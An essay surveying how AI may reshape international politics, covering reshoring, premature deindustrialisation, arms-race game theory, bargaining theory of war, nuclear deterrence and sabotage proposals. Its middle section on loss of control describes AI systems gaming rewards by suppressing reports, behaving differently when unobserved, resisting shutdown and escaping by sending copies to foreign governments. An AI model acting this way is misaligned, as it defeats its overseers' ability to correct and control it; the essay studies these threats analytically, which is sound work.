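A second argument is that replacing workers with robots could shift power among states directly, even if voters were not angry and every government remained stable. Many poor countries have grown by making cheap goods for rich ones, and Wright noted that robots could remove this advantage.

A shirt might take $6 of labour to make in a rich country and $1 in a poor one, plus $1 to ship. The poor country can then supply it for $4 less. If robots that cost the same everywhere take over nine-tenths of the work, labour costs fall to 60 cents and 10 cents. Shipping still costs $1, so the imported shirt now costs 50 cents more than the local one. A firm would do better to build the factory near its customers, which economists call reshoring.

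Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, add two other dangers. AI may reduce the need for natural resources as well as labour, which would hurt countries that export raw materials. It may also create markets in which the leading firms, mostly in rich countries, take nearly all the gains. Poor countries' terms of trade would then worsen, so their exports would buy fewer imports. They fear that this could undermine the rapid progress of the past fifty years in reducing poverty.

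AI may displace office work before factory work. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) point to information technology services and telemarketing, which firms in rich countries have often moved abroad. Software can replace workers in these industries without any advance in robotics. Abungu and colleagues expect factory work to follow as AI improves robots, which would leave poor countries with less bargaining power and make them more dependent on rich ones.

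The export route was already narrowing before modern AI. Manufacturing's share of employment normally rises as a country develops, then falls as people move into services. Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, studied 42 countries from around 1950 to 2012 and found that those reaching the peak since 1990 have done so at about a third of the income of those that peaked earlier. In Britain, Sweden and Italy the share peaked at incomes of around $14,000 per head, in 1990 dollars, while in India and many African countries it appears to have peaked at around $700. Rodrik calls this pattern, in which countries become service economies without having properly industrialised, "premature deindustrialisation".

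Technology explains much of the decline in factory employment in rich countries. As factories become more productive, their goods get cheaper, but people don't buy enough extra goods to keep all the workers employed. A small developing country, however, sells at world prices and can export whatever its own people don't buy, so better technology in its factories should create factory jobs. Rodrik concludes that such countries deindustrialised mostly because trade exposed them to falling world prices for manufactured goods.

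In his model, a small country's factories gain workers only if their productivity lead over the rest of the economy grows faster than the relative price of their goods falls. If the lead grows by 3 per cent a year and the relative price falls by 4 per cent, the factories lose workers. So a country that installs no robots could still lose factory jobs if robots elsewhere made the goods cheaper.

Losing factories matters because factories can employ people with little education, and their productivity tends to catch up with that of foreign factories. Software and finance can also grow quickly, but they need skilled workers, while street trading and similar services employ many people without making them much more productive. Rodrik suspects that losing factories also does political harm. In Europe, factory workers formed unions and parties that could bargain with elites and keep their side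 of a deal, which scattered traders would find harder to do. He calls these political arguments "no more than hypotheses".

His findings are good evidence that the route can close but weaker evidence that AI will close it. Much of Asia escaped the trend, so the route remained open to successful exporters. Rodrik (2022), in *Prospects for global economic convergence under new technologies*, notes that developing countries generally seemed to be catching up with the richest ones before the pandemic. But the successful exporters would have the most to lose if their customers brought production home.

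Boix thinks even poor countries could manufacture more for their own people if AI makes machines fall in price, as mobile phones did. If machines remain expensive, he expects middle-income countries to stall or decline and the poorest to keep supplying raw materials and tourism. He also thinks democracy is more fragile in these countries because they have less money to compensate those who lose out.

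Elections offer less help to workers displaced by changes in another country. Workers in Dhaka whose factory moves back to a rich country have no vote there, while displaced workers in Ohio can vote against the government that allowed their jobs to disappear. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* argues that American politicians have strong incentives to share the gains from AI at home, but that large and sustained transfers from rich countries to poor ones have little precedent.

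### Is it bigger than earlier industrial revolutions?

In 2019 Wright was relaxed about job losses because AI seemed to him no more disruptive than the original Industrial Revolution or the rise of the internet. He considered the objection that AI was moving faster, quoting Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, who believed that the speed of current breakthroughs had no precedent. Wright replied that making AI work on a large scale meant solving many practical problems that a software update could not fix. He thought health care, which made up about 18 per cent of the American economy, was "as nimble as a supertanker" because of its rules and institutions.

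That was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2019, but language models have weakened it because firms can use them on computers they already own. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, report that more than a third of American firms have built AI into their work, only about three years after ChatGPT's release. Using AI is still much easier than reorganising a firm around it. In the same study, early adoption was associated with more demand for labour and helped the governing Democrats. The practical problems Wright described may therefore have slowed displacement more than they slowed adoption.

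Earlier machines mostly replaced muscle and routine work, and many people moved into jobs that required judgement, language or learning. Boix cites a well-known 2017 forecast in which drivers, clerks and production workers were at high risk from computers, while specialists who develop new ideas were fairly safe. By contrast, *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) suggests that AI may particularly affect non-routine jobs, though it finds that existing models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable. If AI can learn new tasks as quickly as people can, displaced workers may not be able to move into new kinds of work as they did before.

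*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted effects on labour "bigger than any before". Amodei thought AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. Korinek goes further in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, where he told Dorrell that AGI would end the Industrial Age. Whether these forecasts come true depends on how far the technology advances and how quickly firms adopt it.

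Even if Wright is right that the AI shock will be no larger than industrialisation, it could still unsettle many states and change which of them lead. In British towns, life expectancy did not return to its eighteenth-century level until the 1870s. Governments eventually built welfare states to manage the disruption, as Wright points out, but many of the workers who lived through it had died by then. Industrialisation also changed the balance among the great powers. Britain dominated the first wave, but Germany and the United States used twentieth-century technologies at least as well.

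## The case that states will lose control of AI

Steam and steel changed which states led the world, but people still decided how to use them. People might lose that control over an AI system that plans and acts on its own. Computer scientists have proposed reasons why a capable system might pursue goals nobody gave it, and international relations scholars can explain why governments might build one despite knowing the danger.

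Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state racing to build superintelligence runs three risks: its rival may win, the race may start a war, or humans may lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new. If humans lose control, AI could itself become "the hierarch" of the international system.

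### Goals that nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by programming its goals directly, and the score is only a stand-in for what they want. Suppose a ministry trains a system to protect its networks and rewards it when the number of reported intrusions falls. The system can earn the reward by closing security holes or by suppressing the reports. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the sorcerer's apprentice, and add that a system might understand what its designers want and still follow the objective they gave it.

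A good test score does not show which goal a system has, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that aims to protect the network and one that aims to please its examiners will act alike while the examiners can see everything. The two systems may act differently once nobody is checking, or once they have powers they lacked in training. Further tests may not reveal the difference, since advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them.

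Such a system can be dangerous without being malicious or conscious. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose anthill stands where someone with nothing against ants wants to build a hydroelectric dam.

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no risk of a shutdown. An AI system that protects a ministry's network, for example, would do so better if nobody could switch it off, so it might resist shutdown even if it placed no value on its own existence. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

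Rendall and colleagues point out that this resembles neorealism, a theory that explains what states do mainly by the situation they are in. Because the system of states is anarchic, each state must provide for its own security whatever else it wants. A state that hopes to spread its religion and a state that hopes to be left alone both need an army. Competition also weeds out states that neglect power. Rendall and colleagues expect similar pressures to shape AI. Leaders will demand systems that serve their own country, and systems that accumulate power will gain influence over those that don't. This could end in catastrophe even if every system did what its owner wanted.

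The parallel between states and AI is useful but imperfect. Some neorealists think states mostly want to survive and will stop expanding once they feel secure, so the theory does not clearly predict unlimited power-seeking. Unlike a state, an AI in a laboratory has an authority above it, since its developers can inspect, retrain or delete it. It becomes more like a state only when it has copies and resources beyond their reach. States also expect to last indefinitely, while a system that answers one question and stops has little use for power. The argument therefore applies best to systems that pursue long-term goals with little supervision, which may also be the most useful ones to build. In a 2023 review cited by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

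Rivalry between states could also lead some governments to help an AI escape control. Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested that such a system might send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. The government that built it would then need its enemies' help to shut down every copy.

### Why rivals might cut safety work

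A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. AI complicates this because the time, people and computing power used to control a system could instead be used to make it more capable. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race will leave less time for safety research, discourage rivals from collaborating on it, and keep the public from learning enough to object.

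The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose five projects could each release a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects working towards AGI in 37 countries, and several of their leaders dismissed safety concerns.

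Governments might also take the risk knowingly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the danger was a reason to race. He recommended that the United States build a healthy lead so that it could give up part of that lead to work on safety. This makes some sense, since a country could delay for six months and stay ahead if its lead were a year, but not if it were a week. But the plan depends on China not attacking to prevent the lead, and on Washington choosing to use the lead for safety.

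*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumption behind racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. But a system that can defeat every foreign army can also defeat the army of the state that owns it. The paper also argues that the advantage would be decisive only if the technology improved very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and sudden improvement would leave the least time to work out how to control the system.

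The point about armies is hard to reject for anyone who accepts the assumption. The point about time is less certain, because AI that speeds up weapons research might also speed up safety research. Neither point is a problem for a government that wants advanced AI mainly for economic growth.

### A race between two states

A simple game shows how much the size of the danger matters. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets 1 for winning, 0 for losing and −4 if there is a catastrophe. If both hold back, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

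Suppose a state values winning the race at 1, an even split at 0.5, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −4. The risk of catastrophe is zero if neither state races, 5 per cent if one does and 10 per cent if both do. A state that races alone expects 0.95 minus 0.20, or 0.75, which is better than the 0.5 it gets from mutual restraint. If its rival is already racing, it expects −0.20 from holding back and 0.05 from racing. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race, and each expects 0.05 instead of 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

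If the risks are 15 and 25 per cent, racing alone gives only 0.25. Against a rival that races, holding back gives −0.60 and racing gives −0.625. Holding back is now the best choice whatever the rival does, though by a narrow margin.

| Risk if one races / both race | Rival holds back: hold back | Rival holds back: race | Rival races: hold back | Rival races: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
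| 12% / 18% | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.48 | −0.31 |
| 15% / 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.625 |

Katzke and Futerman think the middle row, which they call a trust dilemma, describes the real situation. Each state does best by copying the other, so either mutual restraint or a race is stable if both states expect it. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than about 63 per cent sure that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect. They also think inspection would be fairly easy because the data centres would be enormous.

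But they assume that states put survival first and regard being at a rival's mercy as no better than extinction, which makes trust harder. Suppose losing to a rival that races is worth −4 and mutual restraint is worth 0.5. Even at risks of 15 and 25 per cent, a state whose rival races now does better by racing too, because racing is worth −2.13 and holding back is worth −4. Holding back is the better choice only if the state is more than 88 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman argue that states need less confidence in each other as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. Here the gap is wider than in the middle row, but the states need more confidence because a state that holds back alone has much more to lose.

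The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which states race despite a high probability of catastrophe, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. A racing state would be destroyed too, so it can't rationally ignore the risk just because others share it. Its choice depends on how much risk its own racing adds. If a rival's race already carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe and joining raises it to 26 per cent, joining is the better choice in the original game, with a payoff of −0.67 compared with −1 for holding back. But neither state would want to start such a race if it trusted the other to hold back.

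*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a win by racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, and safely. In a winner-takes-all contest between equals with little technological uncertainty, the model's formulas make a mutual pause stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state should pause while its rival races only if a catastrophe is nearly nine times as bad. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

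The same formulas cast doubt on Aschenbrenner's plan. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, two equally matched states can sustain a pause. But if one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning when both pause, the weaker state can raise its expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.29 by racing, and the leader then also does better by racing. With these numbers, a lead is more dangerous than near-equality, which Roussel and colleagues describe as the most dangerous position.

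All these games assume that both sides agree about the danger. If one government believes the first row of the table and the other believes the last, the first will race and the second will hold back, even though the second's expected payoff is −0.60. Inspectors can report what a rival is building, but they can't persuade the rival that the danger is real. Roussel and colleagues take open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that states increasingly fear a catastrophe. Much of that evidence concerns what scientists and the public think, which may not indicate what a president would give up.

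In a trust dilemma, believing that a rival is racing is enough to make racing rational, even if the belief is false. This could apply to the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they note that the United States has allowed some exports of advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country in an all-out race.

### Survival interdependence

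The political scientist Nathan Sears thought that dangers of this kind should change what states mean by security. His *Existential Security* (2020) covers human-made threats that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he called the resulting condition "survival interdependence". As Gunitsky (2026) explains it in *We're all going to die?*, each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not they recognise it. For example, a country's army cannot protect it from an AI that another country has let escape.

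Sears warned that treating existential threats as matters of national security could make them worse, and proposed "existential security", which would protect humankind instead of any one nation. He also saw a problem for realists, who believe that states put their own survival first. Such states should want to eliminate existential threats, because no state can survive human extinction, but states have failed to do so.

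Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may fear a rival building superintelligence more than it fears losing control of its own. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build superintelligence. The example answers the objection to realism, but it also supports Sears's warning. China could reason the same way about the United States, and if both governments built superintelligence to reduce the danger to themselves, they would increase the danger to everyone.

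Sears's alternative has its own dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether it would safeguard humanity or globalise power. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project would be hard for anyone else to restrain. Knowing about a shared danger also does not ensure that states act on it. Lewis-Jones argues in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* that the liberal international order has prioritised maintaining the nuclear order and left the threat of nuclear extermination in place.

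### Whether anyone could deter or command an AI

Seva Gunitsky, who served on Sears's doctoral committee, doubts that theories of nuclear deterrence will help with AI. Deterrence requires the power to hurt. Nuclear weapons provide it by threatening each country's cities, but a misaligned AI has no cities or population to lose. Its operators could threaten to shut it down, but the threat works only if the system expects punishment and values its own continuation. Gunitsky wonders whether a system would care about shutdown if its owners, or the system itself, could instantly copy it to another server.

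The threat of shutdown may partly deter an AI system with a long-term goal, because the system usually cannot achieve that goal if it is shut down. This reason to avoid shutdown, an example of instrumental convergence, does not depend on a survival instinct. A system that is indifferent to shutdown cannot be deterred by the threat, but it has no reason to resist being shut down either. The worrying case is a system that pursues a goal and already has copies that states cannot reach.

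Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's classic account of deterrence, in which threats must come with assurances. For an AI, the assurance would be that it can keep running and keep its goals if it behaves well. Developers replace and retrain their models all the time, so the promise would be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues describe the result as a security dilemma between humans and AI, in which both might have reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

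(The best-known proposal for AI deterrence concerns something else. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter one another from bidding for dominance through AI, under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is no use against a system that has already escaped.)

Gunitsky thinks civilian control of the military is a better comparison. It is also a principal-agent problem, since the army that defends a government can overthrow it. Gunitsky cites the political scientist Peter Feaver's view that soldiers' obedience depends on whether they expect the government to detect and punish disobedience. Autocrats who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones, divide the command and restrict communication between units, which makes their armies fight worse. Gunitsky sees the same trade-off between control and effectiveness in AI. Safety measures such as sandboxes, which isolate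 a system from other computers, work by limiting what the system can do.

The comparison between generals and AI is most convincing on the trade-off between keeping control and countering foreign enemies. This trade-off also helps explain the AI race. A ruler who fears foreign enemies more than his own generals will loosen his control over the generals, and a government that fears China more than its own AI may likewise loosen its control over the AI.

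The part about punishment fits less well, for the reason Gunitsky gives when he discusses deterrence. Officers have careers, families and lives to lose. If no comparable threat can deter an AI, detecting its disobedience helps only if there is still time to intervene.

Developers can retrain an AI agent and test it thousands of times, which no defence ministry can do with its soldiers. But a military plot needs many people to agree and keep quiet, and any of them may lose their nerve. Copies of one model may share the same flaw, so dividing command among them would give little protection. Using models from several developers would help, unless similar training had given them similar flaws.

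Katzke and Futerman note that we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and that a superintelligent system would likewise need principles that override its operators' instructions. Otherwise its operators could use it to stage a coup without having to persuade any soldiers. But a system that can refuse orders on principle may be hard to distinguish from one that is getting out of control.

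### Sudden and gradual loss of control

Most of these arguments involve a sudden loss of control, in which a capable system seizes power or escapes before anyone can stop it. States could also lose control slowly, without any rebellion. A foreign ministry might let AI draft its cables, then choose its negotiating positions, then settle routine disputes with other countries' AI systems. Officials could reverse each step at the time, but ten years later few of them may know how to do the work themselves.

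*Reframing AI Loss of Control* discusses a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that economies, cultures and states could drift away from what people want as AI takes over more of the work. They fear this would leave people unable to command resources or influence outcomes. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people: it could dominate them, undermine their ability to get what they need, or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. Domination suggests a sudden takeover, while the other two could develop over decades.

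Competition can also drive a gradual loss of control. A ministry that insists on human approval will negotiate more slowly than one that doesn't, so each may delegate a little more to AI to keep up with the other. No single decision looks like a gamble with human survival, which makes the process harder to resist than an openly dangerous project. Shutdown fails in the gradual case because the country can no longer manage without the system, whereas in a sudden takeover the system prevents it.

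Sudden and gradual loss of control would also affect the global order differently. A sudden takeover could put one AI at the top of a global hierarchy. After a gradual loss, governments might keep their borders, treaties and seats at the UN while AI systems they could not overrule made the important decisions. If several such systems competed, the world might remain anarchic, but with people no longer in charge of the states.

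*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in degrees, and people can lose it without an AI gaining it. A government could lose control of the electricity supply, for example, and still run fair elections. The definition helps track a slow decline, but it also covers many ordinary failures. The paper acknowledges that the potential for loss of control in this sense has long existed. Only a loss that is widespread and hard to reverse would threaten the global order.

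### Would states give up control of their own weapons?

States have strong reasons to keep control of their weapons, because a weapon they can't control does them more harm than good. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* acknowledges that armed forces prefer reliable and predictable systems. It argues that pressure to deploy unsafe AI in wartime depends partly on how much safety measures reduce performance. If controllable systems also work better, competition could make AI safer.

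Some historical evidence supports this objection. Autocrats have accepted weaker armies to avoid coups, which suggests that rulers will sacrifice military power to stay in control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think states could share methods of controlling AI for the same reason, since no country gains when its rival loses control.

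The main reply is that leaders can insist only on reliability they can observe. Testers can find out whether a rifle jams, but a deceptive AI might pass every test and look like the most dependable system available. Rulers who guard against coups have also seen many of them, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence escape. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss the idea as science fiction.

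States have also been willing to loosen human control when they feared losing the ability to fight. The Soviet "dead hand" system, meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders, is a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Weaker states that are losing ground might find such automation particularly attractive. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that in a long war, a government short of trained officials could also turn to AI for intelligence and coordination, though the paper describes its arguments about loss of control as its most speculative.

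The objection is therefore strongest for systems whose faults appear early and hurt their owners first, such as an erratic drone, and much weaker for a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

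## The case that rivalry between states is the greater danger

A war between nuclear powers could kill hundreds of millions of people even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted. Many international relations scholars therefore study AI as they would any powerful new technology, asking whether it will shift the balance of power, lead governments to misjudge a crisis, or give one state a reason to attack another. As *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes, research on advanced AI and war has dealt almost entirely with great powers.

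The danger these scholars describe, war between rival states, could arise without any new technology. Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power, and the weapons for a far worse war already exist. But nuclear powers have so far avoided a full-scale war with one another, so these scholars have to explain why AI would make one more likely.

### Private information

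War kills people and destroys wealth, so two states that could foresee its result would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. His answer is the basis of the bargaining theory of war.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. One has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, in which each side would suffer damage worth 10. Fighting is then worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker one. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war.

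The bargain can fail if each side has private information about its own strength. If the first state thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the second thinks its own chance is 60 per cent, they expect 70 and 50 from a war. Those add up to 120, but the states have only 100 to divide. They could compare their evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and some military advantages disappear once the other side learns of them.

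AI makes it harder for states to judge each other's strength. States can use satellites to count aircraft and missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Even a good estimate may quickly become outdated, because a software update could improve thousands of weapons at once. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. The rival could not prove this advantage without giving the victim a chance to remove it.

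*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, presents opposing views on whether faster progress would make the race safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument seems to depend more on transparency than on speed, because a fast, secret race would shorten the uncertain period but give governments less time to correct their mistakes.

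Uncertainty can also make states cautious. In the same volume, Fearon suggests that commanders who fear hidden intrusions will have less confidence in any complex operation. He thinks cyber weapons could be a mild force for peace if both sides have these doubts. Bargaining fails in the example because both states are too optimistic, so two states that doubted their own systems would find it easier to agree.

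### Commitment problems and preventive war

States that agree about their present strength may still fight if they expect it to change. Suppose a declining state has an even chance of winning a war now but expects that chance to fall to 10 per cent. The prize is worth 100 this year and 300 over all later years. The winner of a war keeps everything, and each side loses 10 by fighting.

The declining state can expect 190 if it fights now. If it waits, its rival might concede all of this year's 100, but later the rival would need to offer only 20, because that is all the declining state could then expect from a war. Waiting is therefore worth at most 120, so the declining state attacks. Both would do better if the rising state gave up this year's 100 and a further 95 later, which would leave the declining state with 195 and the rising state with 205. But once the rising state is stronger, it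 has no reason to keep a promise to give up the 95.

Scholars call this a commitment problem. A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. Power transition theory makes the related claim that major wars are most likely when a rising state is catching up with the dominant one. The size of the shift affects whether the declining state attacks. In the example, it prefers to wait if it expects its chance of winning to stay above one in three.

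Economic growth usually shifts power between states over decades, which gives governments time to adjust. AI could shift it much faster if AI systems began to design better AI systems, a process known as an intelligence explosion. A state falling behind would then have a reason to attack early. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House volume, adds that a state that already had AGI might attack to preserve its lead.

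Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a lead in AI to threaten their survival. A public promise puts its reputation at stake, but an aggressive government might willingly give up its reputation for permanent dominance. Present leaders' good intentions also offer limited reassurance, because leaders change and their ambitions may grow once they can achieve more. Patell and Guest also consider actions that would make aggression difficult or impossible, though many of the stronger options depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

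They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether AI can give anyone such power, or whether the United States would use it. The example gives this some support, since the declining state will wait as long as it thinks the chance of losing its strength is below about 42 per cent. Reassurance can therefore prevent a war even if the rival still has some doubts.

There are other reasons to doubt that AI will lead to preventive war. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction won't fight to prevent it. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies take the lead and then to copy what works.

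Nuclear weapons also make preventive war much less attractive. If the declining state lost 150 in the war instead of 10, attacking would be worth only 50, and it would do better to accept 100 this year and nothing afterwards. But Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China and the United States already dispute its status.

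### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack on a state's nuclear forces. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. He argues that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let another country safely conquer it.

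Nuclear powers can still fight over lesser interests. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which strength and skill matter most, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can win such a crisis if it cares more about what is at stake. Shifts in conventional power therefore matter less, but any serious dispute carries some risk of nuclear war.

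AI could overturn the logic of nuclear deterrence in two ways. It could help an attacker find and destroy all of a rival's weapons before the rival could use them, or make missile defence nearly perfect. Rendall and colleagues cite writers, including Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who worry about one or the other. Ballistic missile submarines are central to the dispute because they are hard to find, and even one that survives could destroy many cities.

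Fearon thinks a disarming strike would have to succeed at too many things at once. If an attacker had to destroy 100 separate targets and had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it would destroy all of them only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it would succeed 90 per cent of the time, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. These figures assume that failures are independent, but a single software fault could spoil the whole attack. The attacker also could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, so it would have little basis for trusting any estimate of its chances.

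The defender can also respond by adding decoys, keeping bombers in the air, and disconnecting command systems from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. A state can also counter missile defences by using missiles that change course unpredictably, or by smuggling bombs into its enemy's territory. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop.

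Some of these countermeasures are themselves alarming. Bombs hidden in foreign cities might fall into the wrong hands, and nobody can recall a missile that needs no contact after launch. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could bring new dangers as well as costs. His argument is good evidence that AI will not easily give one state a safe first strike, but weaker evidence that the world would remain as safe as it is now.

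The remaining disagreement is mostly about time and belief. A defender needs years to build submarines and move warheads, so a sudden advance might give an attacker a temporary advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that such an advantage would not be easy to gain, because decisive superiority may require being many steps ahead and a trailing state can steal or copy the leader's models. An attacker would also have to turn better software into large numbers of working weapons.

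Even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could cause a war. Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to attack first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more that each side in a crisis will fear a first strike by the other. He also disagrees that great-power war is the main danger from AI, and expects worse effects on security from individuals and small groups who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons or to spread distrust. His doubts about superweapons weaken part of the case that rivalry is the greater danger.

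### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to attack AI projects that threaten them, and they base their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this expectation. Each state would openly threaten to sabotage such projects. It might begin by secretly corrupting a model's training, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack.

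Hendrycks's suggested red line is thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether a rival could tell when a project had crossed it. AI agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, and each new model may take over a little more. Inspections would help, but the proposal relies partly on the threat of sabotage to obtain them, and a state that cannot see what its rival is doing will struggle to make that threat convincing.

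Sabotage may also only delay AI development. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a model can return to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI argues that the threat of a delay would do little to deter a government that believes it is competing for world dominance. To deter it, a rival might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

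Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because deterrence then was stable when neither side could expect a first strike to succeed, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires both sides to remain ready to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better security could rule out covert sabotage and leave missiles as the only credible threat.

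Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, because intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects and prepare attacks anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that agreed warnings and inspections could make the agencies' behaviour more predictable, and that even a threat that failed to stop a project might push it towards safer methods. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene.

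Defenders of MAIM deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would lead to nuclear retaliation, and no rival has shut down its power grid. But a blackout is easy to notice, and it may be hard to tell whether a research project has crossed a line. Their stronger reply is that critics of MAIM have to offer something safer than an unregulated race with sabotage.

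Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while hiding, dispersing and defending their own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Resilience works well if superintelligence develops gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, because no single breakthrough would then be worth a war. But if one country could leap ahead in a few months, its rivals would fall behind however well they protected their data centres, and its own defences would make it harder to stop.

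### Invention, adoption and diffusion

How much a state should fear a rival's breakthrough depends on how invention turns into power. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, compared with China's 15 and Europe's three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 per cent. These figures measure the ability to build models, but that ability may not determine who benefits most from them.

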